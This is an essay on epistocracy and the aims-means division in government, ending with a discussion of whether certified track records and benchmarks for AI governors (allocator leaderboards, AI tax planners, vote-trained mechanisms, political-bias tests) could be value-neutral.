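Someone who believes in rule by the wise may see no need for a standard that all citizens share. Patients often disagree with doctors, but nobody concludes that medicine has no experts. If some people judge better than others how much liberty a fall in crime is worth, they could write the scoring rule themselves, or govern without one. Tomas's objections would then carry little weight.

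### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

*The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) lists three claims that Estlund finds behind most arguments for epistocracy: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of these answers than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. A nutritionist may know what someone should eat, but this doesn't give the nutritionist the right to make them eat it.

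Superior wisdom might still justify authority if nobody could reasonably deny who had it. Estlund thinks claims about who is wise rarely meet this condition. A person who doubts that the pope is a moral expert is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the pope really is one. Estlund assumes this without trying to prove it.

The hardest case for the argument is a proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted nearly everyone to have a vote and better-educated people to have several. His plan keeps the advantage of consulting many people, which Aristotle cited against rule by a few, and it relies on education, which is easier to identify than wisdom. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely. But it doesn't follow that a country where only some people are educated would do better by giving them extra votes.

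Educated people may share a bias that cancels the benefit of their education. They may be disproportionately rich and white, for instance. Mill's supporters could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and sex. They could also correct for religion if a critic raised it. But the sample might still contain an unusual number of racists, which would be very hard to test for, or have some other damaging trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that such a suspicion need not be crazy, given the history of privileged electorates, and that this is enough to defeat the proposal even if the suspicion is false.

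This argument allows for right answers to questions of value. Tomas could be mistaken about detention without trial and still have a qualified objection to obeying people whose claim to wisdom depends on his being mistaken. Appealing to a ruler's track record raises the same difficulty, because Tomas can accept that the ruler has raised some score further than anyone else and still reasonably deny that raising it shows wisdom.

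### Does the objection also rule out democracy?

Mulligan objects in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that the same reasoning would defeat democracy. One argument for trusting large electorates comes from a theorem by Condorcet. If each voter independently has a 52 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority vote among about 2,600 people will do as well as a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time. But real voters may share biases that cancel this advantage. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that Americans underestimate the benefits of trading with foreigners, and evidence that Barack Obama lost votes because of racism in 2008. A reasonable person could suspect that the whole electorate chooses worse than a well-selected part of it would. Mulligan argues that an objection that defeats every plausible government can't be a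 good reason for rejecting one of them.

Estlund has tried to counter this reply by arguing that equal voting needs less justification. Under majority rule, Vera may lose one vote and win the next, whereas someone with fewer votes than a neighbour is always at a disadvantage. Mulligan answers that the natural starting point would be no government, and that democracies already give unelected officials great power over citizens.

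Mulligan's objection is strongest against suspicions that nobody can describe or test, and weaker against a citizen who can say exactly what is wrong with the proposed experts. Tomas knows they would hold suspects for four weeks without charge, and he thinks that is unjust.

Brennan asks what entitles incompetent people to power, instead of what entitles experts to it. It would be wrong to enforce a guilty verdict if the jurors had ignored the evidence or disliked the defendant's religion, and he thinks the same principle applies to elections. He would therefore require people to pass an exam before they could vote. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that some reasonable people could object to any such exam. But they could also object to the minimum voting age, which excludes some capable 17-year-olds, and he considers it a greater injustice to let incompetent voters impose their choices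 on others.

Whoever wrote the exam would have to take sides in the disagreement over aims. In one of Brennan's own examples, one candidate would undermine civil liberties but help the economy grow, and the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A voter who thinks the threat to civil liberties settles the matter could reasonably say that this choice requires no economics, even though economics seems an obvious subject for the exam. Vera and Tomas would want different exams for the same reason they want different scores.

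### How could a novice check a claim to moral wisdom?

Goldman's novices can trust an astronomer because they can eventually check the astronomer's claims by looking at the sky. The philosophers Michael Cholbi and Sarah McGrath have argued that moral judgments can't be checked this way. Suppose an adviser tells Tomas that it is right for the police to hold a suspect for two weeks but wrong to hold one for four. Tomas will never be able to observe whether the adviser is correct. He can only compare the advice with his own view, and if his view were reliable enough to test the adviser, he would have little need for the advice.

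Even if moral experts exist, other people can't tell who they are, and the experts themselves don't need to find one. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. McGrath emphasises that people have no independent access to moral facts, whereas they can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window. Philosophers also disagree about what the credentials would be. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise but differ about what it consists in.

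The problem has partial solutions. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that people often have to act before they have thought a question through. If Tomas repeatedly disagrees with a friend at first but adopts the friend's view a week later, he has evidence that the friend judges better under time pressure. He can also learn from the friend's conduct outside politics whether the friend is biased or careless.

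An adviser can also give reasons for the verdict. Cholbi's *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that experts need to know moral theory to give expert advice to non-experts. Tomas can examine an explanation, although he has to judge that too.

Novices can also test a politician's factual claims. If a minister promised that the detention power would cost £50 million a year and it cost £200 million, both Vera and Tomas can hold this against the minister. Such checks show who makes reliable forecasts, but not who is right about how much liberty to give up. Vera and Tomas disagree on that question, so each will judge an adviser's answer by their own view.

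### Can citizens choose the aims and leave the means to experts?

A common response is to let citizens decide what the government should achieve and have experts work out how to achieve it. The experts would then need no special moral insight, and Goldman's test would apply again, because novices could check whether the experts had met the aim.

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher and defender of democracy, proposed a division of labour of this kind in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and legislators and officials find the means. This makes politics more manageable for ordinary people, who would need "an immense amount of social science" to judge the means themselves, as Christiano puts it in a passage Brennan quotes.

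In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan discussed a version of rule by the wise called values-only voting. Van Bouwel's *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy* explains that citizens would vote on goals, such as economic growth or protecting the environment, but not on policies.

The economist Robin Hanson has developed the most exact proposal, which he calls futarchy. Its slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs".

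1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which officials calculate after the results are in.
2. For each proposed law, people trade two contracts. Both pay according to national welfare at a later date, but one is valid only if the law passes and the other only if it fails.
3. If the first contract has a clearly higher price, traders expect the country to do better with the law, and the law passes.
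4. The organisers cancel trades in the contract that didn't apply and return the money. They later pay the holders of the other one.

People who forecast badly lose money, so they have a reason to learn more or stop betting. A trader's job title and general reputation for wisdom don't matter.

Suppose national welfare combines an index of safety and prosperity with an index of liberty, and both will stay at 100 unless the four-week detention law passes. Traders expect the law to raise the safety and prosperity index to 110 and lower the liberty index to 80. The contracts pay £1 for each point of national welfare.

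| Weight on liberty | Price if the law passes | Price if it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £101 | £100 | The law passes |
| 40% | £98 | £100 | The law fails |

The traders make the same forecasts in both rows, and Vera and Tomas could accept them all. The result depends on whether liberty gets more than a third of the weight. Hanson's measure of national welfare is itself a scoring rule, and representatives would have to agree on it before anyone could place a bet.

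Prices may also be misleading for a reason unrelated to values. If traders think the law will pass only when other news is good, they will pay more for the first contract even if the law does no good.

### Problems with separating aims from means

Aims are usually incomplete. A vote to put the environment ahead of growth doesn't settle how much growth to give up or which rivers to clean first. Van Bouwel argues that experts have no special authority over such choices, since they may understand a trade-off better than others without knowing how much of one aim to give up for another. Citizens could vote on a longer list of detailed aims, but majorities may then contradict one another, much as the criteria did in the discussion of Arrow's theorem.

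Means can also raise moral objections that the people who chose the aim never considered. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, imagine citizens who tell their legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life. The legislators then ban private handguns and abortion. Many citizens would be outraged, because they see the right to own a gun or to end a pregnancy as an aim in itself. To prevent this, they would have had to rank all their aims in advance, which would be extremely demanding. Tomas could vote for less burglary and get four-week detention. He could ask for a list of forbidden means, but then citizens would be voting on means again.

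Even an aim that sounds precise can contain a choice about values. Suppose citizens vote to reduce poverty, and officials count a household as poor if it has less than 60 per cent of the median income. In a recession, the median falls from £30,000 to £24,000, which lowers the poverty line from £18,000 to £14,400. A household whose income drops from £16,000 to £15,000 then no longer counts as poor. A fixed poverty line would avoid this, but it would ignore how far poor households fall behind everyone else when the country grows richer.

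Inflation raises a similar problem. Suppose food and rent go up by 10 per cent and everything else by 2 per cent. A household that spends £20,000 a year, 70 per cent of it on food and rent, faces inflation of 7.6 per cent. A household that spends £80,000, 30 per cent of it on food and rent, faces 4.4 per cent. Official price indices usually weight goods by total spending, so the richer household counts four times as much and the overall figure is 5 per cent. If the two households count equally, it is 6 per cent. A government that had promised to keep inflation below 5.5 per cent would have kept its promise on the first measure and broken it on the second.

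Landa and Pevnick also doubt that citizens could make experts stick to the chosen aims. Suppose citizens ask for the smallest possible gap in wealth between racial groups, and a representative narrows the gap and says nothing more was possible. Only someone with considerable expertise could tell whether this was true or whether the representative had put some private goal first. In later work, Christiano suggests that citizens can rely on people who understand part of an expert's subject, and on experts who check one another. Futarchy offers another check, since anyone who thinks a proposed law would narrow the gap further can make money by betting on it.

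People may not know what to aim for until they have learned something about the means. Van Bouwel describes French parents of children with muscular dystrophy. Scientists had long told these parents that little could be done until researchers understood the causes. The parents thought much could be done to prolong and improve their children's lives, even without a cure. They founded an association in which a board of parents directs the research and a subordinate council of scientists advises the board. The parents also insist on moving from basic research to treatments when they think the time has come, so they help to choose the means.

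The division between choosing aims and choosing means can still work for a limited task. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target and left the Bank of England to choose the interest rate. Anyone can check whether the Bank has hit the target. Higher interest rates may put some people out of work, but parliament can change the target or the Bank's powers if it considers the harm too great.

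Giving experts the whole of government would be much harder on people who disagree with the aim. Suppose Vera belongs to a majority of 60 per cent that votes to judge everything by economic growth. The experts deliver growth and receive an excellent official score at the next election. Tomas's main complaint is that their policies ignored liberty, but the score leaves that out. The policies aren't illegitimate just because Tomas lost the vote, but losing gives him no reason to accept the majority's score as proof that the rulers governed well.

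### Is there such a thing as superior political judgment?

In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, Reiss (2019) rejects the comparison between political experts and pilots or surgeons. A pilot and the passengers agree that arriving safely matters more than arriving on time. Political decisions usually involve several goals with no agreed ranking, and an expert has no better access than anyone else to the values that decide between them.

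Reiss adds that goals are often vague. People who want equality may disagree about whether a country where everyone but the party elite is poor is more equal than a richer country with a wide spread of incomes. Even when people agree on a precise goal, experts may not know how to reach it. In a 20-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions, many of them about politics. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually did worse than simple methods that extended past trends.

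Brennan objects that Tetlock compared the experts with Berkeley undergraduates, who are not typical voters, and asked unusually hard questions. He thinks economists agree on a good deal, including the benefits of free trade. Reiss answers that this agreement is mostly among mainstream economists, and that calling free trade good for a country already involves a value judgment. In David Ricardo's example, England specialises in cloth and Portugal in wine. Total output rises, but English winemakers and Portuguese sheep farmers lose their livelihoods, and economics can't settle whether the gain outweighs their loss.

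In *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, Gibbons (2021) replies that voters also need facts that no social scientist disputes, such as what each candidate proposes, how the government spends its money and who passed which law. Voters who don't know these things can reward or blame the wrong politician, or vote for policies they don't want. A minimal epistocracy could give more power to people who know such facts, even if every finding in social science were controversial. Gibbons leaves open whether this would improve government.

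This answers Reiss's claim that epistocrats can't identify better-informed voters. It would also help people use track records, since a voter has to know who was in power before judging what they did. But Vera and Tomas know all the basic facts about their government and would both pass the test, so it couldn't settle their dispute.

Reiss's denial of superior political judgment seems too sweeping. A ruler who causes a famine through an avoidable mistake has judged badly by almost anyone's values, and some rulers are better than others at foreseeing such disasters. His argument is much stronger when the choice is between growth and equality, or security and liberty. Van Bouwel discusses a reply by Cyril Hédoin, who would let governments rely on findings in social science once confidence in them passes a threshold. This could make forecasts more trustworthy, but it wouldn't settle whether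 to give up some liberty for more safety.

### What if each citizen should follow a different expert?

Viehoff argues that even if some people have superior judgment about values as well as facts, they are unlikely to have authority over a whole country. The argument starts from the premise that the reason to obey an expert is to make up for one's own poor judgment. Unlike Estlund's argument, it doesn't depend on what reasonable people could accept.

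Obedience helps only if people can recognise the expert more reliably than they can answer the original question. Suppose Tomas makes the right decision 65 per cent of the time, a true expert does so 80 per cent of the time, and an impostor 40 per cent. If Tomas picks out the expert only half the time, he will be right 60 per cent of the time by obeying, so he would do better to trust himself. He gains from obeying only if he recognises the expert more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

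A government makes one set of laws for everyone, so many citizens must also recognise the same expert. Viehoff thinks the case for expert rule fails to meet this requirement in a society with many moral outlooks. Two people with different views about medicine can agree that a doctor's patients tend to recover, but when they judge a record of moral decisions, each has to rely on their own considered view of what was right. Tomas may have good reason to follow an adviser who has often anticipated his later conclusions about liberty, while Vera has equally good reason to follow someone else. Each might decide better as a result, but no adviser would have authority over both.

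Looking for general virtues instead, such as fairness and careful reasoning, would not help citizens single out one ruler, because too many people have them. A more distinctive virtue, such as a special sensitivity to injustice, would single someone out, but Vera and Tomas would recognise it in different people.

Viehoff also considers the possibility that people might obey the wise without knowing that they are wise. Small children benefit from their parents' better judgment without understanding why they should obey. A country might similarly obey everyone who held a certain title, if the title usually went to people with good judgment. But the power and money that came with the title would attract people who lacked that judgment. Citizens who didn't know what the title was supposed to indicate would be slow to notice that its holders' judgment had declined.

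The argument would be weaker in a small community with shared values, where people disagree less. It also leaves room for authority over a narrower task. For example, if citizens have already voted to limit the spread of a disease, they may have a duty to follow the chief scientist's instructions on how to do it.

### Do elections already choose the wise?

Landa and Pevnick think we don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy. Elected representatives hold far more power than other citizens, and a well-designed system can make them more competent. They say this is possible, but that many existing democracies fail to achieve it.

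Holding office can improve anyone's decisions. A representative is far more likely than an ordinary voter to cast the deciding vote on a law, and so has more reason to study it. This could be dangerous if representatives served only themselves, but they risk losing office if voters dislike the results. Voters have an easier job because they can notice that the economy is doing badly, or that there have been no terrorist attacks, without knowing which policies would achieve a better result.

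Elections can also select better people. Voters compare the incumbent's record with what they know of the challengers, and weak candidates may decide not to run. Some bad rulers will still win, but over time voters should remove more of them than they elect.

This arrangement avoids much of Estlund's objection. Holding office would have the same effects even if all citizens started out equally able, so nobody needs to accept that some are wiser. If representatives turn out to share a bias, voters can replace them, whereas Mill's plan gave voters no way to replace graduates with extra votes. *Stability in Liberal Epistocracies* notes that Brennan reserves the word "epistocracy" for systems that distribute power by competence as a matter of law, which excludes an ordinary elected government, however able its members are. The label matters less than whether elections can do what Landa and Pevnick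 hope.

Landa and Pevnick's hope for elections is most realistic when voters agree about which results are good. If a bias produces slumps and blackouts, almost everyone will want a new government. But Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that citizens may keep disagreeing about what counts as bias. Suppose elections alternate between majorities that think like Vera and majorities that think like Tomas. Each will remove a government that the other considers competent, and rulers may not improve by either side's standard. In Ferejohn's model, a ruler could also exploit such divisions to stay in office while doing very little. Landa and Pevnick hope that well-run public debate will focus voters' attention on a few results, and they expect elections to secure a minimum level of welfare rather than the best possible government.

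### What can a good record still justify?

Viehoff separates the question of why people should obey a ruler from the question of whom they should put in office. Arguments about epistocracy often treat the two as one. If a president has authority because she won a fair election, Tomas should obey her laws whether or not he thinks she is wise. He and Vera can still each vote for the candidate they consider wiser by their own standards, and the winner's authority won't depend on which of them read the records correctly.

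A track record can therefore be good evidence for choosing a ruler even though it gives nobody a right to rule. Its factual part is useful to everyone. A candidate who has run a large city without corruption, kept to budgets and accurately forecast the effects of policies has shown abilities that both Vera and Tomas would want in a ruler who shared their aims. They would welcome these abilities less in a ruler who didn't. If Tomas expects a candidate to expand detention without trial, for example, proof that the candidate can carry out plans is a reason for him to vote for someone else.

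Records may persuade more people when they are used to reject a candidate than to choose one. Brennan argues that it is easier to make a case for excluding the incompetent than for empowering experts, and this applies to candidates as well as voters. People who disagree about which governor was best may agree that one who falsified the crime figures shouldn't govern again. A formal ban would still need a definition of falsification and a trustworthy body to apply it, and a government could use either against its opponents.

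Writing a required score into a constitution would be riskier. Viehoff warns that the qualities a country needs in its rulers can change over decades, so a rule that selects for the qualities needed now may exclude people who could solve later problems. Voters who choose a government for four years run less of this risk. A rule that only candidates with a strong record on growth could stand for president would also commit every later electorate to Vera's priorities, even when most voters agreed with Tomas.

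## Would a certified record for an AI governor favour one side's values?

A rule that only candidates with a strong record on growth may govern would commit a country to Vera's priorities, even if the candidates were machines. An AI governor is an AI system with authority to make public decisions, rather than just advise the people who make them. Unlike a politician, it could build a track record before taking office, because testers could run the same system through thousands of simulated terms. The record would be certified if an official or independent body checked the results and vouched for them as proof of fitness to govern.

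A simulated country may not behave like a real one. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI simulations of policy against public records of real cases, points out that researchers have rarely compared such simulations with what actually happened. Better simulations could fix this, but even with a perfect one, the testers would still need a scoring rule to decide which results were good.

### A leaderboard for AI allocators

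*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt at such a record. It put 20 AI models in the role of a "sovereign allocator", which hands out work to a community of 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The work was mathematics problems and factual questions, in 63 sequences of 50 tasks. The researchers built each sequence so that the same models in the community tended to do well throughout. If one failed at a task, the allocator could give the task to another.

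The researchers measured efficiency as return on investment, which is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. They measured fairness as one minus the Gini index of how many tasks each member had received, so fairness is 1 when everyone gets the same number. The score multiplies the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

An allocator can raise efficiency by giving the most able members most of the work, or raise fairness by sharing it out. The table shows how some of the 20 models ranked on each measure.

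| Model | Overall | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1st | 3rd | 11th |
| Kimi-K2 | 3rd | 1st | 15th |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 4th | 15th | 1st |
| Grok 4 | 16th | 2nd | 20th |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17th | 18th | 5th |

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same overall score, 22.20, although Grok 4 was among the fairest allocators and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the most efficient. Grok 4 would rank second for someone who cared only about fairness and last for someone who cared only about efficiency.

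The formula settles such disputes by letting a doubling of fairness offset a halving of efficiency. Amartya Sen's 1976 formula for incomes, which put Governor A narrowly ahead of B, has the same form. Other formulas are equally easy to write and can reverse a ranking. Suppose allocator X has a fairness of 0.8 and a return of 40, and allocator Y has a fairness of 0.5 and a return of 60. Multiplying fairness by return puts X ahead by 32 to 30. If the scorer uses the square root of fairness instead, which makes fairness count for less, Y wins by 42.4 to 35.8.

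Shi and colleagues chose multiplication so that no allocator could score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. Their own comparisons suggest that it doesn't prevent this. They also scored four simple rules that involve no judgment at all:

| Rule | Score | Models it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever has had the fewest | 36.46 | 20 |
| Give each task to one of the members with the best returns so far | 31.24 | 20 |
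| Choose at random | 27.63 | 15 |
| Choose from the six members with the best returns so far | 17.01 | 0 |

The efficiency-only rule was less fair than any of the models but outscored them all. A body that certified the highest scorer would have to certify the rule that always favours the least-served member, which wins because the score counts only efficiency and fairness. That rule might be a sensible way to share out chores, but hardly anyone would want it to run a country.

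Newer models have since replaced all 20, so the leaderboard rankings no longer matter much. But anyone who tested the newer models with the same formula would make the same judgment about how much efficiency to give up for fairness.

### Taxes to suit either objective

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project at the software company Salesforce, used AI to design income taxes. It simulated a small economy in which AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses over ten tax years. The workers learned to earn money without working too hard, and an AI planner learned which tax rates best met its objective. The simulation treats work as a burden on the worker, whereas Shi and colleagues treat each task as a benefit to whoever receives it, though real jobs can be either.

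The planner's objective was either the workers' average well-being, with more weight on people who earned less before tax, or equality multiplied by productivity. The researchers compared the planner's taxes with a version of the US federal income tax and with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez tax always beat the US tax on weighted well-being, but the US tax often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity. Someone comparing these two tax systems would therefore need to know which objective to use.

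The planner adapted to whichever objective it was given. In an economy with four workers, it beat the Saez tax by more than 8 per cent on weighted well-being and by more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, it set different taxes for the two objectives. Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any objective as an advantage of the method. That freedom is useful in a research tool, but it also means that the planner's success can't show that the designer chose a good objective. The researchers add that the results are not ready for real policy.

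Some results would satisfy people with different values. In the project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner raised equality by 47 per cent compared with an economy without taxes, while productivity fell by 11 per cent. The product of the two, which gives them equal weight, rose by about 31 per cent. A judge who gave equality less weight than productivity would still prefer the planner's taxes if a given percentage change in equality mattered at least about 30 per cent as much as the same change in productivity. People who think redistribution is wrong in itself would reject the taxes whatever the figures.

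### Does a vote remove the ranking or only choose whose it is?

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to avoid writing an objective of their own. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained an AI system to design a scheme for sharing money that people would vote for. The voters played an online game for real money in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller number, or 10 in the equal version. Everyone decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a referee shared it out.

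The referee could follow several familiar principles. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Principle | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

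Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. An AI system then searched for the scheme that would win most votes from these imitations. The researchers tested its schemes on new groups of people, used the new data to improve the imitations, and repeated the process. The final scheme broadly followed the liberal egalitarian principle, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had.

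People played ten rounds under this scheme and ten under a rival before voting. The AI-designed scheme won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian scheme and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian scheme, close enough to an even split that the difference could be chance. It also won 63.3 per cent against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

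The researchers also trained the system on imaginary players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, the resulting scheme paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2 per cent of voters preferred the scheme based on how real people behave. Training an AI system to win votes may therefore lead it to look after a minority, at least when the majority depends on that minority.

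Voting has an advantage over a formula, because players could weigh fairness against their own winnings without putting a number on either. But 45.5 per cent of voters preferred the liberal egalitarian scheme to the winner, and the AI system would have learned a different scheme from an electorate of people like them. The make-up of the groups also mattered, since the poorer players outnumbered the richest by three to one in every unequal game. Koster and colleagues argue that this matches real societies, but accept that the method could favour majorities over minorities elsewhere. They suggest building protections for minorities into the objective, but someone would have to choose those protections.

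The vote therefore determines whose ranking the AI system follows. This may be enough for the weaker kind of neutrality, in which people accept a rule as fairly chosen even when it goes against them. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government" and would leave decisions to elected humans.

### Whose values do AI models start with?

An AI governor with no declared objective would still have to rank competing values. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the value rankings of 23 AI models with those of 1,649 people in the United States. Both groups chose between pairs of values in the same ten scenarios. In one scenario, a user with few savings wants help writing a letter resigning immediately after a bad day at work. An assistant that puts autonomy first writes the letter, while one that puts helpfulness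 first goes through the user's finances before writing anything.

| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

About 37 per cent of the people put first a value that none of the models put first. The largest majority in the study, 74 per cent of the people, chose autonomy in a scenario about satire, while most of the models chose against it.

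These scenarios are weak evidence of how a model would govern, because they concern assistants and users can instruct a model to behave differently. But they suggest that a model would not be neutral by default. Mitic and colleagues calculate that two models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, would match people's values better on average than all 23. That could help people who each choose their own assistant, but a country can't give each citizen a different governor.

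Using human judgment as the benchmark for a model is itself a choice of standard. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how models and people judge the same divisions of goods, and also checks the models against several formal definitions of fairness, because no single definition is universally accepted. A certifying body could require an AI governor to agree with most people or to satisfy one of these definitions, and its verdict might depend on which requirement it chose.

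### Is a politically even-handed model a neutral governor?

AI companies have begun to test whether their models treat political opponents alike. They had a commercial reason, since the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. The order's supporters thought it corrected a slant that developers had put in, but people who favour diversity, equity and inclusion policies would be unlikely to accept its definition of neutrality.

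Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one of the most detailed tests. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, such as one for a case for Democratic health policy and one for a case for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged every pair of answers, including its own, on whether the two were equally thorough and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

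In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. OpenAI had run its own test a month earlier and found GPT-5 less biased than its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The findings are compatible because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own earlier models, while Anthropic compared it with other companies' models. Newer models have since replaced these, and a later Anthropic safety report still has a section on political even-handedness.

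The tests themselves contain value judgments. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and it weighted every topic equally, although it thought an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the AI models used as judges differed, and that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

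Testers also have to decide which positions are opposites. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and measures whether models are equally warm and helpful about both. Some people would say one member of a pair deserves more criticism, and they would see equal treatment as a bias.

Unequal treatment can have causes other than political sympathy. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well three models informed people about political parties. With good information, the scores for different German parties were between 94 and 99 per cent. When information about the parties' positions was missing, one model's score for the left-wing party Die Linke fell 28 points below the others. The gaps came mostly from inaccuracy and misplaced confidence, and very little from partiality.

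Even a perfect score would not make a model a neutral governor. Suppose parliament sends an AI governor the bill that lets the police hold suspects for four weeks without charge. The governor could write equally good speeches for Vera and Tomas, but it would still have to sign or veto the bill. Doing nothing would keep the old law in force, which would please Tomas. A two-week compromise would suit people who wanted a limit near that, but Tomas would still see it as a violation of suspects' rights.

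Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar point about AI systems that keep several goals separate instead of adding them up. Such a system can identify the options that no other option beats on every goal, but it eventually has to pick one of them. Spizzirri sees three ways to do this: applying a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a human each time. Asking a human would be practical for a few large decisions, but the human would then be governing on exactly the questions that divide Vera and Tomas.

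Tests of equal treatment can still provide useful evidence about impartial administration. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests something close to this by giving models legally equivalent conflicts between different countries. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba rejected the question's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs. Every other model did so in at most 2.8 per cent. Vera and Tomas could both want a governor that passed this test, whatever they thought of the laws it applied.

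### What could a certificate vouch for?

The simplest certificate would give each AI governor a single score, as Shi and colleagues do. Voters could compare candidates at a glance, and a parliament could easily write a pass mark into law. Vera and Tomas would argue about the formula, just as they do with human rulers, but the formula would matter more because developers can train an AI system directly on a score, as Zheng and colleagues trained their planner. The formula's weights would then influence everything the governor did. If the formula left out detention without trial, training would not teach the governor to avoid it.

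A certificate could instead report growth, inequality, detentions and other results separately and leave citizens to apply their own weights, though they would still disagree about which results to include. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that anyone measuring how far a policy helps people flourish should first state who the beneficiaries are, how far ahead to look and how to account for the distribution of benefits. Ruan would also set critical thresholds, below which gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss. Such a threshold could express Tomas's refusal to trade away the right to a trial, if citizens agreed to include it.

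Separate past results wouldn't tell citizens how the governor would choose when two goals conflicted in future. Testers could find out by giving the AI the same case repeatedly and changing one number each time. They might ask whether it would sign the detention bill if burglary would fall by 5 per cent, then by 10 per cent, and so on. If it signed whenever the fall was at least 30 per cent, Vera and Tomas would know more about how it traded liberty for safety than most politicians reveal about their own choices. A certificate that reported these answers would show citizens whose side the governor was likely to take, though it would not be neutral.

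Those findings would hold only for the instructions used in the test. When Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for unequal allocations, the models' average fairness rose by 0.08 and their efficiency fell. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A certificate would therefore have to cover the governor's instructions and settings as well as the model, and expire if any of these changed.

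A narrower certificate would cover how well an AI system had achieved an aim its owners declared in advance. This relies on the division between aims and means, and works best where nearly everyone shares the aim. For example, in September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services website, and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption. Vera and Tomas would both welcome that. Rama remained responsible for Diella under the president's decree, so the title didn't make it an AI governor in the full sense.

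A long run of clean tenders could be good evidence that such a system worked, if the certifying body was independent of the people who built it. In December 2025, a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation into suspected tender-rigging there.

Agreement about bribery also doesn't settle everything a procurement minister decides. Suppose a foreign company offers to build a school for €10 million, and a local one offers to build it for €10.4 million and train 30 apprentices. Neither has bribed anyone. Someone has to decide whether the apprenticeships are worth €400,000, and a perfect record of honest tenders wouldn't show that Diella's answer was better than anyone else's.

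Citizens who expect to keep disagreeing might prefer a governor that could serve whichever aims they chose later. Testers could give the system Vera's weights, then Tomas's, then many others, and certify how well it did with each. Zheng and colleagues' planner did well with both objectives, which is encouraging. Language models may be harder to redirect. Even under Shi and colleagues' strongest threats and rewards, most models' fairness stayed below 0.6. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tests a related ability by asking models to answer as five political types, such as a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, and checking whether their answers differ.

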